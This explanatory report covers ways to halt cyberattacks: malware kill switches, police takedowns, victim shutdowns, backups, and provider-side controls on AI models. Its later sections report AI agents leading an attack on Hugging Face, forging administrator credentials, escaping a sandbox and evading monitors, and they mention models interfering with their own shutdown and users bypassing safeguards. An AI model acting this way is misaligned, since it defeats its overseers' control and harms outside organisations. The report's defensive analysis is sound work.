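WannaCry began spreading at about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday 12 May 2017. It got into computers through the same flaw in Windows file sharing that NotPetya used in June. Microsoft explained in an analysis written during the attack that an infected computer searched for others with the flaw, both on its own network and at random internet addresses. Each newly infected computer did the same, without anyone having to open an attachment.

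Many organisations had not installed Microsoft's March fix. *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's study for Sophos, reports that more than 97 percent of detections came from computers running Windows 7. Early accounts had blamed old computers running Windows XP.

On each machine, WannaCry encrypted the files, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps on the same disk and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. In England it locked staff out of their devices at 34 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts and at 595 general practices. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

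### The unregistered address

Before encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry tried to connect to the same long, meaningless web address. It quit if the connection succeeded, and otherwise went on to encrypt files and spread. Nobody owned the address when the attack began, so on an ordinary computer the connection always failed.

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, was on holiday that day. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), which he published under the name MalwareTech, describes how he came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. to reports of NHS systems failing across the country. He got a copy of the malware from a friend, ran it on a test machine and saw it contact the unregistered address, so he registered the address.

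This was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year. Attackers often use them to control infected machines. Whoever registers one can direct its traffic to a server called a sinkhole, count the infected machines and help warn their owners.

WannaCry stopped working almost immediately, but Hutchins did not realize it. Seconds after the address went live, an analyst at another company could not get the same copy of the malware to run, and neither of them understood why. At about 6:30 p.m., a colleague told Hutchins that registering the address had set off the encryption, while another researcher had posted that it had stopped the malware. Hutchins ran his copy again and nothing happened. When he made the address unreachable from his test machine, WannaCry encrypted the machine. Together, the two results showed that the registration was protecting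 everyone else.

By Hutchins's account, he registered the address at least five and a half hours after the attack began. That was soon enough to save many organisations because WannaCry took most of a day to reach its victims. It would probably have been too late against malware that spread as fast as NotPetya.

The number of computers that the registration saved is hard to estimate. The National Audit Office reports that at 21 further NHS trusts, systems contacted the address but nobody was locked out. Some may have caught WannaCry after Hutchins had disarmed it, but others may have contacted the address as part of their own security checks. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) claims that the registration averted 16 million ransoms in the first two weeks. This figure probably counts connections, and one infected machine can connect many times.

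### Why the attackers included the check

Hutchins thinks WannaCry's creators more likely added the kill switch to hide the worm from researchers than to stop it if it got out of hand, and Mackenzie agrees. Researchers usually study malware in a sandbox, and some sandboxes answer every web request so that the malware appears to be online. An answer from an address that nobody owns therefore suggests that the malware is in a sandbox, where its creators would want it to quit.

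Another malicious program, Necurs, uses a safer version of this trick. It tries five random addresses and quits only if all five return the same response. WannaCry always tried the same address, so once that address was registered, WannaCry got the response it would have received in a sandbox on every computer that could reach it.

Grooten (2017) finds neither explanation convincing in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*. He argues that any competent attacker would have expected a researcher to register the address quickly, and that better methods existed for both purposes. Whatever its purpose, the check was a mistake that later attackers could easily avoid.

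### What the registration could not do

The kill switch did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted. The program checked it only when starting, and a successful connection did not give the victim a decryption key. Mackenzie warned in 2019 that paying the ransom would not help either, because the attackers were not monitoring payments or supplying a decryption tool. Victims without a separate backup had probably lost their files.

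The protection also failed on computers that could not reach the address. Many organisations route web traffic through an intermediate server called a proxy, which WannaCry could not use. Microsoft advised these organisations to set up a server inside their own network to answer in place of the real one. Administrators normally block addresses that malware contacts, but Microsoft told them not to block this one, since doing so would disable the protection.

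As soon as the news was public, someone began flooding the sinkhole with traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. IBTimes UK's *What are the WannaCry hackers doing now?* attributes the flood to the people behind WannaCry, but Hutchins, whom it quotes, identified only the type of botnet. If the flood had knocked the sinkhole offline, new infections would have encrypted files again.

### Versions without the check

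New versions of WannaCry appeared within two days, including one that differed from the original mainly in the address it checked. Matt Suiche (msuiche, 2017, *WannaCry*) found the new address in the code in less than a minute and registered it on 14 May. He reported that this had stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the new version. The next day, Check Point Research announced in *WannaCry* (2017) that it had registered the address for another version, and that this address was receiving about one connection a second.

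Suiche also examined a version with no working check. It could spread but could not encrypt anything because the part containing the ransomware was damaged.

This harmless version and its relatives eventually became the dominant forms of WannaCry. Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers in the last three months of 2018, and Mackenzie found 12,481 different WannaCry files among them. He obtained 2,725 of these files, which accounted for nearly 98 percent of the attempts. All of them bypassed the check and contained damaged ransomware. The most common was the file that Suiche had examined in May 2017.

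Within two days, someone had disabled the kill switch by editing the compiled program, without needing the source code. Luckily, the copy they edited was already damaged. If they had started from an undamaged copy, a second wave of encryption could have followed, and registering an address would not have stopped it.

The original WannaCry had not disappeared either. Jamie Hankins, one of the researchers who maintained the address, said it had prevented about 60 million "ransomware detonations" in June 2019 alone. Sophos had seen the original file only 40 times in its three months of data. Both figures can be right, because a copy that reaches the address quits before it attacks another computer, so Sophos would never see it. Hankins's figure probably also counts the same machines repeatedly. Even so, somebody has to keep the address working for as long as infected machines remain.

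### Blocks that work on one machine at a time

Some defences stop malware only on the computers where someone has installed them. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, recommended that administrators protect computers against WannaCry by adding an "inoculation" entry to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

A local block like this works without an internet connection, and an attacker can't disable it everywhere by flooding one server. But an organisation has to know about the block and install it on every computer, usually through its management plane, before the malware arrives. It might also have had to update the block against WannaCry, because new versions with altered registry entries appeared the same weekend. A local block would have helped Maersk against NotPetya only if it had already been in place, since nobody could have installed it across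 the company once the malware was spreading.

### Police removals of Emotet and PlugX

Emotet was a botnet that spread by email. The criminals behind it used it to install other malware, including QBot and Trickbot. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

The infected computers were still set up to accept commands from Emotet's servers. Police used this to send them a new configuration that made them report to servers run by the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police (Vumetric's *Emotet malware forcibly removed today by German police update*, 2021). Police also sent a file that uninstalled Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's clock (SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*).

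The legal position was unusual because the infected computers were in many countries. Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) quotes the US Justice Department as saying foreign police had replaced the malware "on servers in their jurisdiction" with their own file. Police therefore changed only servers they had authority over, but the file also ran on private computers abroad.

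US authorities got court approval for a similar operation against PlugX, a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. This version belonged to Mustang Panda, a group the FBI says China paid to develop it. The French security company Sekoia found the group's control server in September 2023, and French police had control of it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX could already delete itself on command, so police only had to send the command.

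The FBI first tested the command to make sure it did not affect anything else on the computer. Beginning in August 2024, it then obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania to delete PlugX from computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. The FBI did not warn the owners in advance, in case the hackers found out and changed the malware (TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*). Internet providers notified the owners afterwards.

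Sekoia's technique was also used in ten countries under a separate legal framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that 59,475 removal commands were sent to 5,539 internet addresses, or about 11 per address. Neither figure gives the number of computers, because several can share an address and one computer may need more than one attempt.

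These operations removed malware that was already installed, which Hutchins could not do by registering an address. But the PlugX operation took 16 months from the discovery of the server to the last warrant. Police had that long because PlugX was built for spying and stayed quietly on its victims' computers. A wiper would have destroyed its victims' data before anyone could ask for a warrant. Removing one program also doesn't necessarily remove others that came with it, so a computer cleared of Emotet could still have had Trickbot.

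### Shai-Hulud and the dead man's switch

JavaScript programmers download much of their code as ready-made packages from a public registry called npm. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through these packages. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, described it to Krebs on Security (2025) as "a supply chain attack that conducts a supply chain attack".

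The first version sent stolen data to a single web address, which soon stopped working because it received too much traffic. This stopped the theft, but a researcher told Krebs on Security that one newly infected person could restart the spread, especially a "super-spreader" whose packages many others use.

A second version followed in November. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. It posted them publicly on GitHub and used the developer's npm account to add itself to as many as 100 of the developer's packages, according to Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a cloud-monitoring company. Other developers then downloaded those packages. The worm ran before installation finished, which Unit 42 says greatly widened its reach. Unit 42 counted more than 25,000 malicious GitHub repositories, but they belonged to only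 about 350 users.

GitLab (2025), which runs a service similar to GitHub, reported that this version had a dead man's switch, a trigger that fires when a signal stops arriving. If the worm was cut off from the channels it used to spread and to send out stolen data, it would try to destroy the user's files.

Researchers described the trigger for the deletion differently. According to Datadog Security Labs, the worm tried to delete the user's home directory, which holds the user's own files, only if it could neither copy itself nor send data out. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* reports that it tried to do so if it could not log in to GitHub or could not obtain access keys for npm or GitHub. Defenders could safely close one channel but not both if Datadog's account is right, whereas closing even one might set off the deletion if Kroll's is.

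GitHub and npm could remove infected packages fairly safely, since that protected people who had not yet installed them and did not stop infected computers from logging in. The usual next step is to suspend the affected accounts and cancel their access keys. That would stop the worm from using those accounts, but it could also make infected computers start deleting files, possibly all at about the same time. Leaving the accounts open would let the worm keep spreading and publishing passwords.

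The platforms could try to avoid the choice by making the worm's uploads appear to succeed. GitHub, for example, could accept stolen data from an infected computer but hide it from the public, much as a sinkhole accepts connections without passing on any commands. This would probably work until an attacker wrote a version that checked whether its uploads were publicly visible.

Weaver proposed that npm require a person's explicit approval every time a package is published. The worm could then copy itself only if developers approved updates they had not made. By Datadog's account, it would not delete anything, because it could still send out data. Some developers publish updates automatically, so they would find the extra step a nuisance and might approve requests without reading them.

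### What a malware kill switch needs

| Malware | What the copies depended on | Who could control it | Effect of using that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, original | One web address had to stay unreachable | Anyone who registered it | New infections did nothing |
| WannaCry, edited versions | No address | Nobody | None |
| Emotet | The criminals' servers | Police, after seizing them | Removed the malware |
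| PlugX | The spies' server | French police, after taking it over | Removed the malware |
| Shai-Hulud, second version | GitHub and npm | The two platforms | Could stop the spread, but also delete files |

A kill switch works everywhere only if every copy of the malware depends on the same thing. Edited versions of WannaCry spread freely because they no longer had that dependency. A defender also has to gain control of the thing the malware depends on before the damage is done. Gaining control took Hutchins an afternoon and the French police about ten months. Finally, using the kill switch must not cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. The second version of Shai-Hulud probably met the first two conditions, but it did not meet the third.

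Spies and thieves need a connection to their malware to receive data or send new commands, and defenders can try to take over that connection. An attacker who only wants to destroy data can use a wiper that carries everything it needs and runs without contacting anybody, so the most destructive kind of malware is also the least likely to have a kill switch. A wiper built around a hosted AI model loses this advantage, because it depends on a service that the model's owner can switch off.

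## What happens when a victim disconnects its own systems?

Few victims can count on finding a kill switch in the malware, so most have to rely on isolation, which means cutting a machine, account or network off from others to stop an attack spreading. Isolation works against almost any malware and needs no outside help, but it also stops legitimate work. The companies' own shutdowns caused much of the loss at Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 and Colonial Pipeline in 2021.

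### From one account to the whole company

| What the victim cuts off | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One account or key | Anything new the intruder does with it, on any machine | The intruder's other accounts, and commands already sent |
| One machine | Spread from that machine, and damage to folders it shares with others | Encryption or deletion on the machine itself |
| One network segment | Spread between the segment and the rest of the network | Spread inside the segment |
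| The whole organisation's network links | Spread from any machine to another | Malware already on each machine, and attacks on the organisation's cloud services |

Suspending an account disrupts the least work, and it can stop an attack that uses no malware. But at Stryker, suspending only the stolen administrator account would have left the intruders in control, because they had reportedly created a second one. Management software also usually holds commands for offline devices, so a laptop that was off during such an attack could erase itself when it reconnects, unless somebody has cancelled the command.

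Ransomware can keep encrypting files on a disconnected machine because it usually carries the public key it needs. Suppose a program encrypts 200 megabytes a second on a machine that holds 500 gigabytes. Encrypting everything would take about 42 minutes. If someone unplugs the network cable after five minutes, the program has already encrypted 60 gigabytes and will encrypt the other 440 unless somebody stops it.

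A network segment is a part of the network, such as one factory, that a firewall separates from the rest. A firewall is a device that controls which traffic can pass. Blocking all traffic at the firewall contains the attack even if nobody knows which machines inside the segment are infected. This fails if the intruder is already on both sides of the firewall, or if a forgotten connection bypasses it.

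If the whole organisation disconnects, nobody has to guess where the intruder is. But staff lose access to email, orders and stock records, and the organisation's cloud services remain open to anyone with a stolen password.

Disconnecting machines one at a time can also provoke the attacker. CISA warns that intruders may be reading the victim's messages and may launch ransomware widely before the network goes down if they see a response starting. It advises victims to coordinate the isolation by phone or another channel the intruder can't monitor. This is a reason to disconnect many machines at once, even though that causes more disruption.

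### Why victims should disconnect before powering off

Turning a machine off stops the encryption at once, but it also erases the machine's working memory. That memory may hold malicious programs that the intruder never saved to disk, or traces of the intruder's connections to other machines. Investigators use this evidence to find out how the intruder got in and which other systems need attention.

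The memory may also hold the symmetric key, although carefully written ransomware erases it after encrypting the files. If the key is still there, a specialist who copies the memory in time can sometimes recover it. In the JADEPUFFER attack, the agent's code displayed the key once and never saved it, so the memory of a machine that had handled the key could briefly have held the only copy.

CISA therefore tells victims to power a device down only if they can't disconnect it. This advice is sensible for most machines, but it is harder to follow when a machine is visibly encrypting files that have no backup. In the example above, the victim loses another 12 gigabytes with each minute of waiting and may not find a usable key. The choice is easier with a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a larger one. An administrator can usually pause it and save its memory to disk, which stops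 the encryption and keeps the evidence.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its computer systems worldwide after attackers struck on 31 August 2025. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) of 2 September, JLR described this as "proactively shutting down our systems". The company made no cars for about five weeks.

The most detailed public account of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) is *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a New York Times report that relies on unnamed people familiar with the investigation. In June 2025, a hacker published an internal address from JLR's network. The company responded by updating software and rebuilding an old server that its factories relied on, but a Russian group was already inside the network. When the group attacked, it warned JLR not to involve the British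 authorities and said it would make contact within 72 hours, but it never asked for money. Investigators have not established whether the Russian government directed the attack.

The ransomware was meant to encrypt the backup servers as well as the main ones. According to Goldman and colleagues, JLR prevented the attackers from taking control of its entire global network by shutting down within hours. JLR calls the shutdown a "precautionary measure" in its *Annual Report 2026* (2026), but does not explain how far the intruders had got.

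The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a UK body that estimates the cost of major cyber incidents, put the loss to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. Most of the loss came from lost production of cars and parts at JLR and its suppliers. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a loan backed by personal assets.

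The estimate now looks too high. The Centre made it in October and assumed that production would rise steadily from 8 October, when JLR began restarting, to full output in early January. JLR (2026) reported in its results for the following quarter that output was back to normal by mid-November. The Centre estimated that each week without production cost JLR's UK manufacturing £108 million. A steady recovery loses half the normal output on average, so it would cost JLR about £690 million if it lasted until early January, but about £290 million if it ended by mid-November. Subtracting the £400 million difference lowers the UK total to roughly £1.5 billion, and suppliers presumably lost less than the Centre expected too.

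JLR's direct costs were much smaller. JLR (2025) recorded £196 million of cyber-related costs for the quarter ending in September, not counting lost sales. Goldman and colleagues put the cost to the company at about $350 million for the financial year. JLR's annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell by much more, from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but JLR (2026) also blames US tariffs, the Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models.

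Shutting down early did not make JLR's recovery quick. JLR lost more production time than Stryker, which could not make products for almost three weeks after intruders erased tens of thousands of its devices. The two companies are too different for a close comparison, but JLR's experience suggests that much of the delay comes after the attack has stopped. A company has to check or rebuild each system before reconnecting it, because an intruder with even one remaining way in can attack again.

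JLR might still have lost far more if it had left its systems on. If the attackers had encrypted the backup servers, the company might have had to rebuild without backups. Too little is public about the intrusion to judge whether a smaller shutdown would have been enough.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline supplies nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in its office network. Colonial's chief executive told Congress that a control-centre supervisor then ordered the whole pipeline to stop (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). Staff began closing it at about 5:55 a.m., and 15 minutes later they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were shut.

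The supervisor could act quickly because Colonial lets every employee stop work if they believe its systems are unsafe.

Colonial closed the pipeline to keep the ransomware from reaching the separate network that controls it, because nobody yet knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread. As far as Colonial knew a month later, the ransomware had encrypted only office systems. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that managers also feared lasting damage to the company's systems, which could have delayed fuel deliveries even longer.

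Reopening took far longer than closing. Staff ran some local lines by hand within hours, but Colonial did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May, more than five days after the shutdown. Staff first had to scan the company's systems for malware, and they drove over 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline. Colonial can carry more than 100 million gallons a day, so a complete stop of that length would delay over 500 million gallons. The manual deliveries reduced that amount somewhat, but the East Coast still had shortages and panic buying.

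Colonial also paid the attackers $4.4 million, most of which the Justice Department later recovered, according to Fortune (2021). Stopping the pipeline could protect the control network but not decrypt the office systems. Blount said he paid because he wanted every available tool to restart the pipeline.

Blount credits his staff's response with stopping the malware from spreading. That is hard to confirm, because investigators found no evidence that the hackers had targeted, or meant to target, the pipeline's physical systems, and the malware might have stayed in the office network anyway. But the supervisor could not have known at 5 a.m. whether it would spread, and wrongly assuming it would not could have led to damage to the equipment that moves the fuel.

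Better preparation can let a company shut down fewer systems. If a company has strictly separated its factory or pipeline controls from its office network, and has tested running them with the office network off, it has good reason to keep them on during an attack. Production may still stop after a few days if staff can't see orders or arrange deliveries.

### What decides how quickly a victim recovers

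A victim needs backups to recover data that was destroyed before it disconnected its systems, but attackers often try to destroy the backups too. Backups are hardest to destroy when they are disconnected from the network, like a tape in a cupboard or a disk that staff unplug after copying, because no remote command can reach them. However, somebody has to make these copies by hand, so they are often older than automatic ones. Unalterable storage is more convenient. It stays connected but prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a copy before a set date. It protects the data only if the intruder can't make that date earlier or delete the whole storage account.

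Backups also need their own administrator accounts. In many companies, one server manages logins for the network, and an intruder who takes it over may be able to log in to the backup system. Cloud backups have a similar weakness if the account that runs the live system can also delete the backups. The US government has revised its standard advice, CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide*, to address cloud backups.

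Delayed deletion also helps, but a delay of 48 hours, like Railway's, doesn't cover a weekend. If an intruder deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data may be gone. A week's delay would cover an ordinary weekend and most public holidays, but it would mean storing the deleted data for longer.

Backups are also more useful if they go back to before the break-in. The intruders in Mandiant's investigations had typically been inside for 14 days before anyone found them, and the group at JLR had been there since at least June. A company in JLR's position with only 30 days of backups would have had no copy from before the break-in. It could still restore its documents, but would need to rebuild programs and accounts from clean sources in case the intruder had altered them.

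Restoring a large company's systems takes time even when every backup is intact. Copying 100 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours at full speed, and 500 terabytes takes more than four and a half days. Checking the data and reconnecting programs add more time.

A company can find out how long restoration takes by rehearsing it on empty machines. The rehearsal may also reveal missing backups. Maersk had not backed up its domain controllers, and it would probably have discovered this before NotPetya if it had tried to rebuild a small part of its network from backups alone.

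### Applying the same limits to AI agents

These measures also limit what an AI agent can destroy, whether an attacker controls it or it makes a mistake. The most important is to deny the agent's accounts access to the backups. After that, the owner can restrict the agent's permissions on the live data.

An agent with standing access can reach live data at any time, even when its task doesn't involve that data. The owner can have the agent work on a copy, and issue a credential for the live system only when a task requires it. The credential should cover only that task and expire soon afterwards. Owners also have to remove old credentials from any files the agent can read, since the agent at PocketOS used a token it had found in a file.

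For deletions, the owner can require a second approval from a person whose account the agent can't use. That person should see exactly what the agent would delete and whether it is live data. The storage system should enforce the rule, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough, as the Replit deletion showed. The owner can let the agent delete test data without approval, which keeps the number of requests low enough for people to read them.

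A limit on how much an agent can change helps when the other protections fail. Suppose a database holds one million records and the storage system lets each agent delete up to 100 an hour. In a 12-hour night, one malfunctioning agent could delete 1,200 records, or 0.12 percent of the total. But 700 agents, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, could together delete 840,000. The organisation therefore needs a shared limit for all its agents as well as one for each.

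The limit has to cover changes as well as deletions, because an agent can destroy a record by encrypting it or replacing its contents with blanks. The storage system must also treat a command to delete a whole database as the deletion of every record in it, or one command could bypass the limit. Some legitimate jobs, such as deleting thousands of closed customer accounts, will exceed any limit low enough to be useful. A person can approve a higher limit for such a job after checking that a recent backup exists and that the agent can't reach it.

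## What can an AI company switch off, and what is beyond its reach?

A company that hosts an AI model can interrupt an attack that depends on the model by refusing requests from one customer or from all customers. It doesn't need access to the victim's network to do this.

### From one key to a whole model

A program that uses a hosted model normally sends an access key with each request. The key is a long string of characters that identifies the customer. Cancelling it is the narrowest step a company can take.

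| Step | Who is affected | Speed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | Every program that uses the key | New requests fail almost at once, after the company learns which key to revoke |
| Ban an account | One customer, with all of its keys | Similar, but the user may open another account |
| Disable tools | Everyone whose agents need those tools | OpenAI paused work with tools in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face incident |
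| Stop a group of agents | Whoever is running them | OpenAI began on the day of the alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended |
| Stop one model | All of its users | Anthropic did this on the day of a government order |
| Halt training | The company's researchers, and customers waiting for the next model | OpenAI has done it twice, for two weeks and for 11 days |

These steps take little time. As with a victim's own response, most of the delay comes from finding out that something is wrong and what is causing it.

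### Malware that carries its own key

Some malware calls a hosted model during the attack, so it has to carry an API key. In 2025 SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, searched for such programs on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes two methods, one that looks for the recognisable format of each AI company's keys and another that looks for prompts written into a program. A search of a year's uploads found over 6,000 different keys in more than 7,000 files. Most of these files were harmless ones in which somebody had exposed a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

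The researchers also found MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware to use a language model. Its operator chooses between ransomware and remote control of the machine, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then writes the code. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone has used it against a real victim, so it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testers.

Malware like this can't get new code from the model after the AI company revokes its key. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* points out that MalTerminal also contacts a version of OpenAI's service that the company has since deprecated. Companies usually switch deprecated services off eventually. This routine maintenance would disable MalTerminal even if its key were still valid, much as Hutchins disabled WannaCry without meaning to.

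Before the company can revoke the right key, somebody has to obtain a copy of the malware, find the key inside and report it. This could easily take longer than the attack. In the New York University experiment, the program began encrypting files about 75 seconds after it started. Revoking the key is therefore more likely to protect later victims than the first one, and it doesn't restore files that are already encrypted.

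An attacker can also put several keys in each copy, or use stolen ones. The number of exposed keys on VirusTotal suggests that stolen keys are not hard to find. Revoking a stolen key also cuts off the customer it belongs to. In one of Unit 42's cases, the agents continued their attack through the victim's AI services, so cutting off that access could have stopped the victim's legitimate AI applications too.

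### Blocking a user or a single request

Anthropic and Google have both disclosed bans on malicious users. A ban covers all of a customer's keys, including any the company has not yet found in malware. But a company often discovers misuse by reviewing patterns in past requests, and an agent may have finished its work by then.

A classifier can act sooner. It is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers as they pass through and blocks those that look dangerous. It can stop a request even if the company doesn't know who sent it. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

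Harmful requests are hard to identify because defenders and attackers ask for similar things. A request to find the flaws in a program may come from its owner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. An attacker can try to avoid being blocked by splitting the work into ordinary-looking tasks, as the New York researchers did when they tested their ransomware.

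### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

Revoking credentials may not be enough while the agents keep running, as OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that rebuilding the software service the agents had misused also wiped an earlier message board, though responders did not yet understand its importance. By 8 July, agents had a new board and had regained internet access.

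On 13 July the agents obtained the service's signing key, the secret it uses to mark credentials as genuine. They could then forge administrator credentials, so cancelling individual credentials would no longer have kept them out.

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack. It also paused any work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume.

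OpenAI has since changed its response to alarms like the one in June, when staff let the test continue. Under the rules in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely serious breach have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If both steps took the full time, the agents could continue for an hour. That would have been a great improvement in July, when the attack on Hugging Face ran for about two days, but it would be far too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, or malware that spreads as fast as NotPetya.

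The monitoring also takes a lot of computing, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 percent of that used by the work it checks. By November, the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This included all internal use with tools, but not all use by customers.

In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, so a developer should stop an agent by cutting off its computing power rather than by telling it to stop.

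### The training pauses

Halting training can be a sensible response to a cyberattack, even though a model in training has no customers. Models now run code and use tools as they train, so an agent can break into a system while it is still learning. OpenAI's agents first used their improvised message board during training.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, while the largest planned runs remained on hold. Anthropic also paused some training and evaluations in 2026.

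OpenAI again paused training and internal use of its frontier models in September, after an agent in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI had improved its monitoring and shutdown systems in the meantime.

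OpenAI had also set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. Some services kept limited outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, which should limit the damage if staff are slow to stop a run.

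Both pauses came after agents had got out. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The company was reviewing its models' past activity, so it probably learned of many of these incidents too late to interrupt them. A training pause also does not stop models that customers are already using.

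### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew two models from all users on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence.

The US government had applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

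The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same code, including weaker models of its own and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the suspension denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result.

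Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

The suspension was fast, but it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, some of whom regained it only after the government approved a set of US organisations on 26 June. In a real emergency, security teams might lose a tool they were using to stop the attack. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A tested way of keeping selected users connected would also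 be useful in a cyberattack, though it would need to distinguish trusted defenders from everyone else.

Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor reports of ways to bypass its safeguards around the clock. The company says that if someone were using a bypass to cause devastating harm, for example to power grids or banks, it would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

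### How far open-weight models trail

None of these steps works on an open-weight model running on an attacker's own hardware, as in PromptLock's case and possibly JADEPUFFER's. AISI explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights also permanently loses the ability to monitor every user.

A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily, and they may not need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

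A developer's ability to switch off a dangerous model is therefore most valuable in the months before an open-weight model can do the same things. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap between closed and open-weight models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. Barry's newer *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills, where closed models were six to seven months earlier. The two estimates overlap and use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

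Results for another open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, show how much the gap depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
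| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine turned into code that can hijack a target, of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, five months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the lag on this test fits AISI's range. But Kimi K3 was much further behind at turning a known flaw into a working attack.

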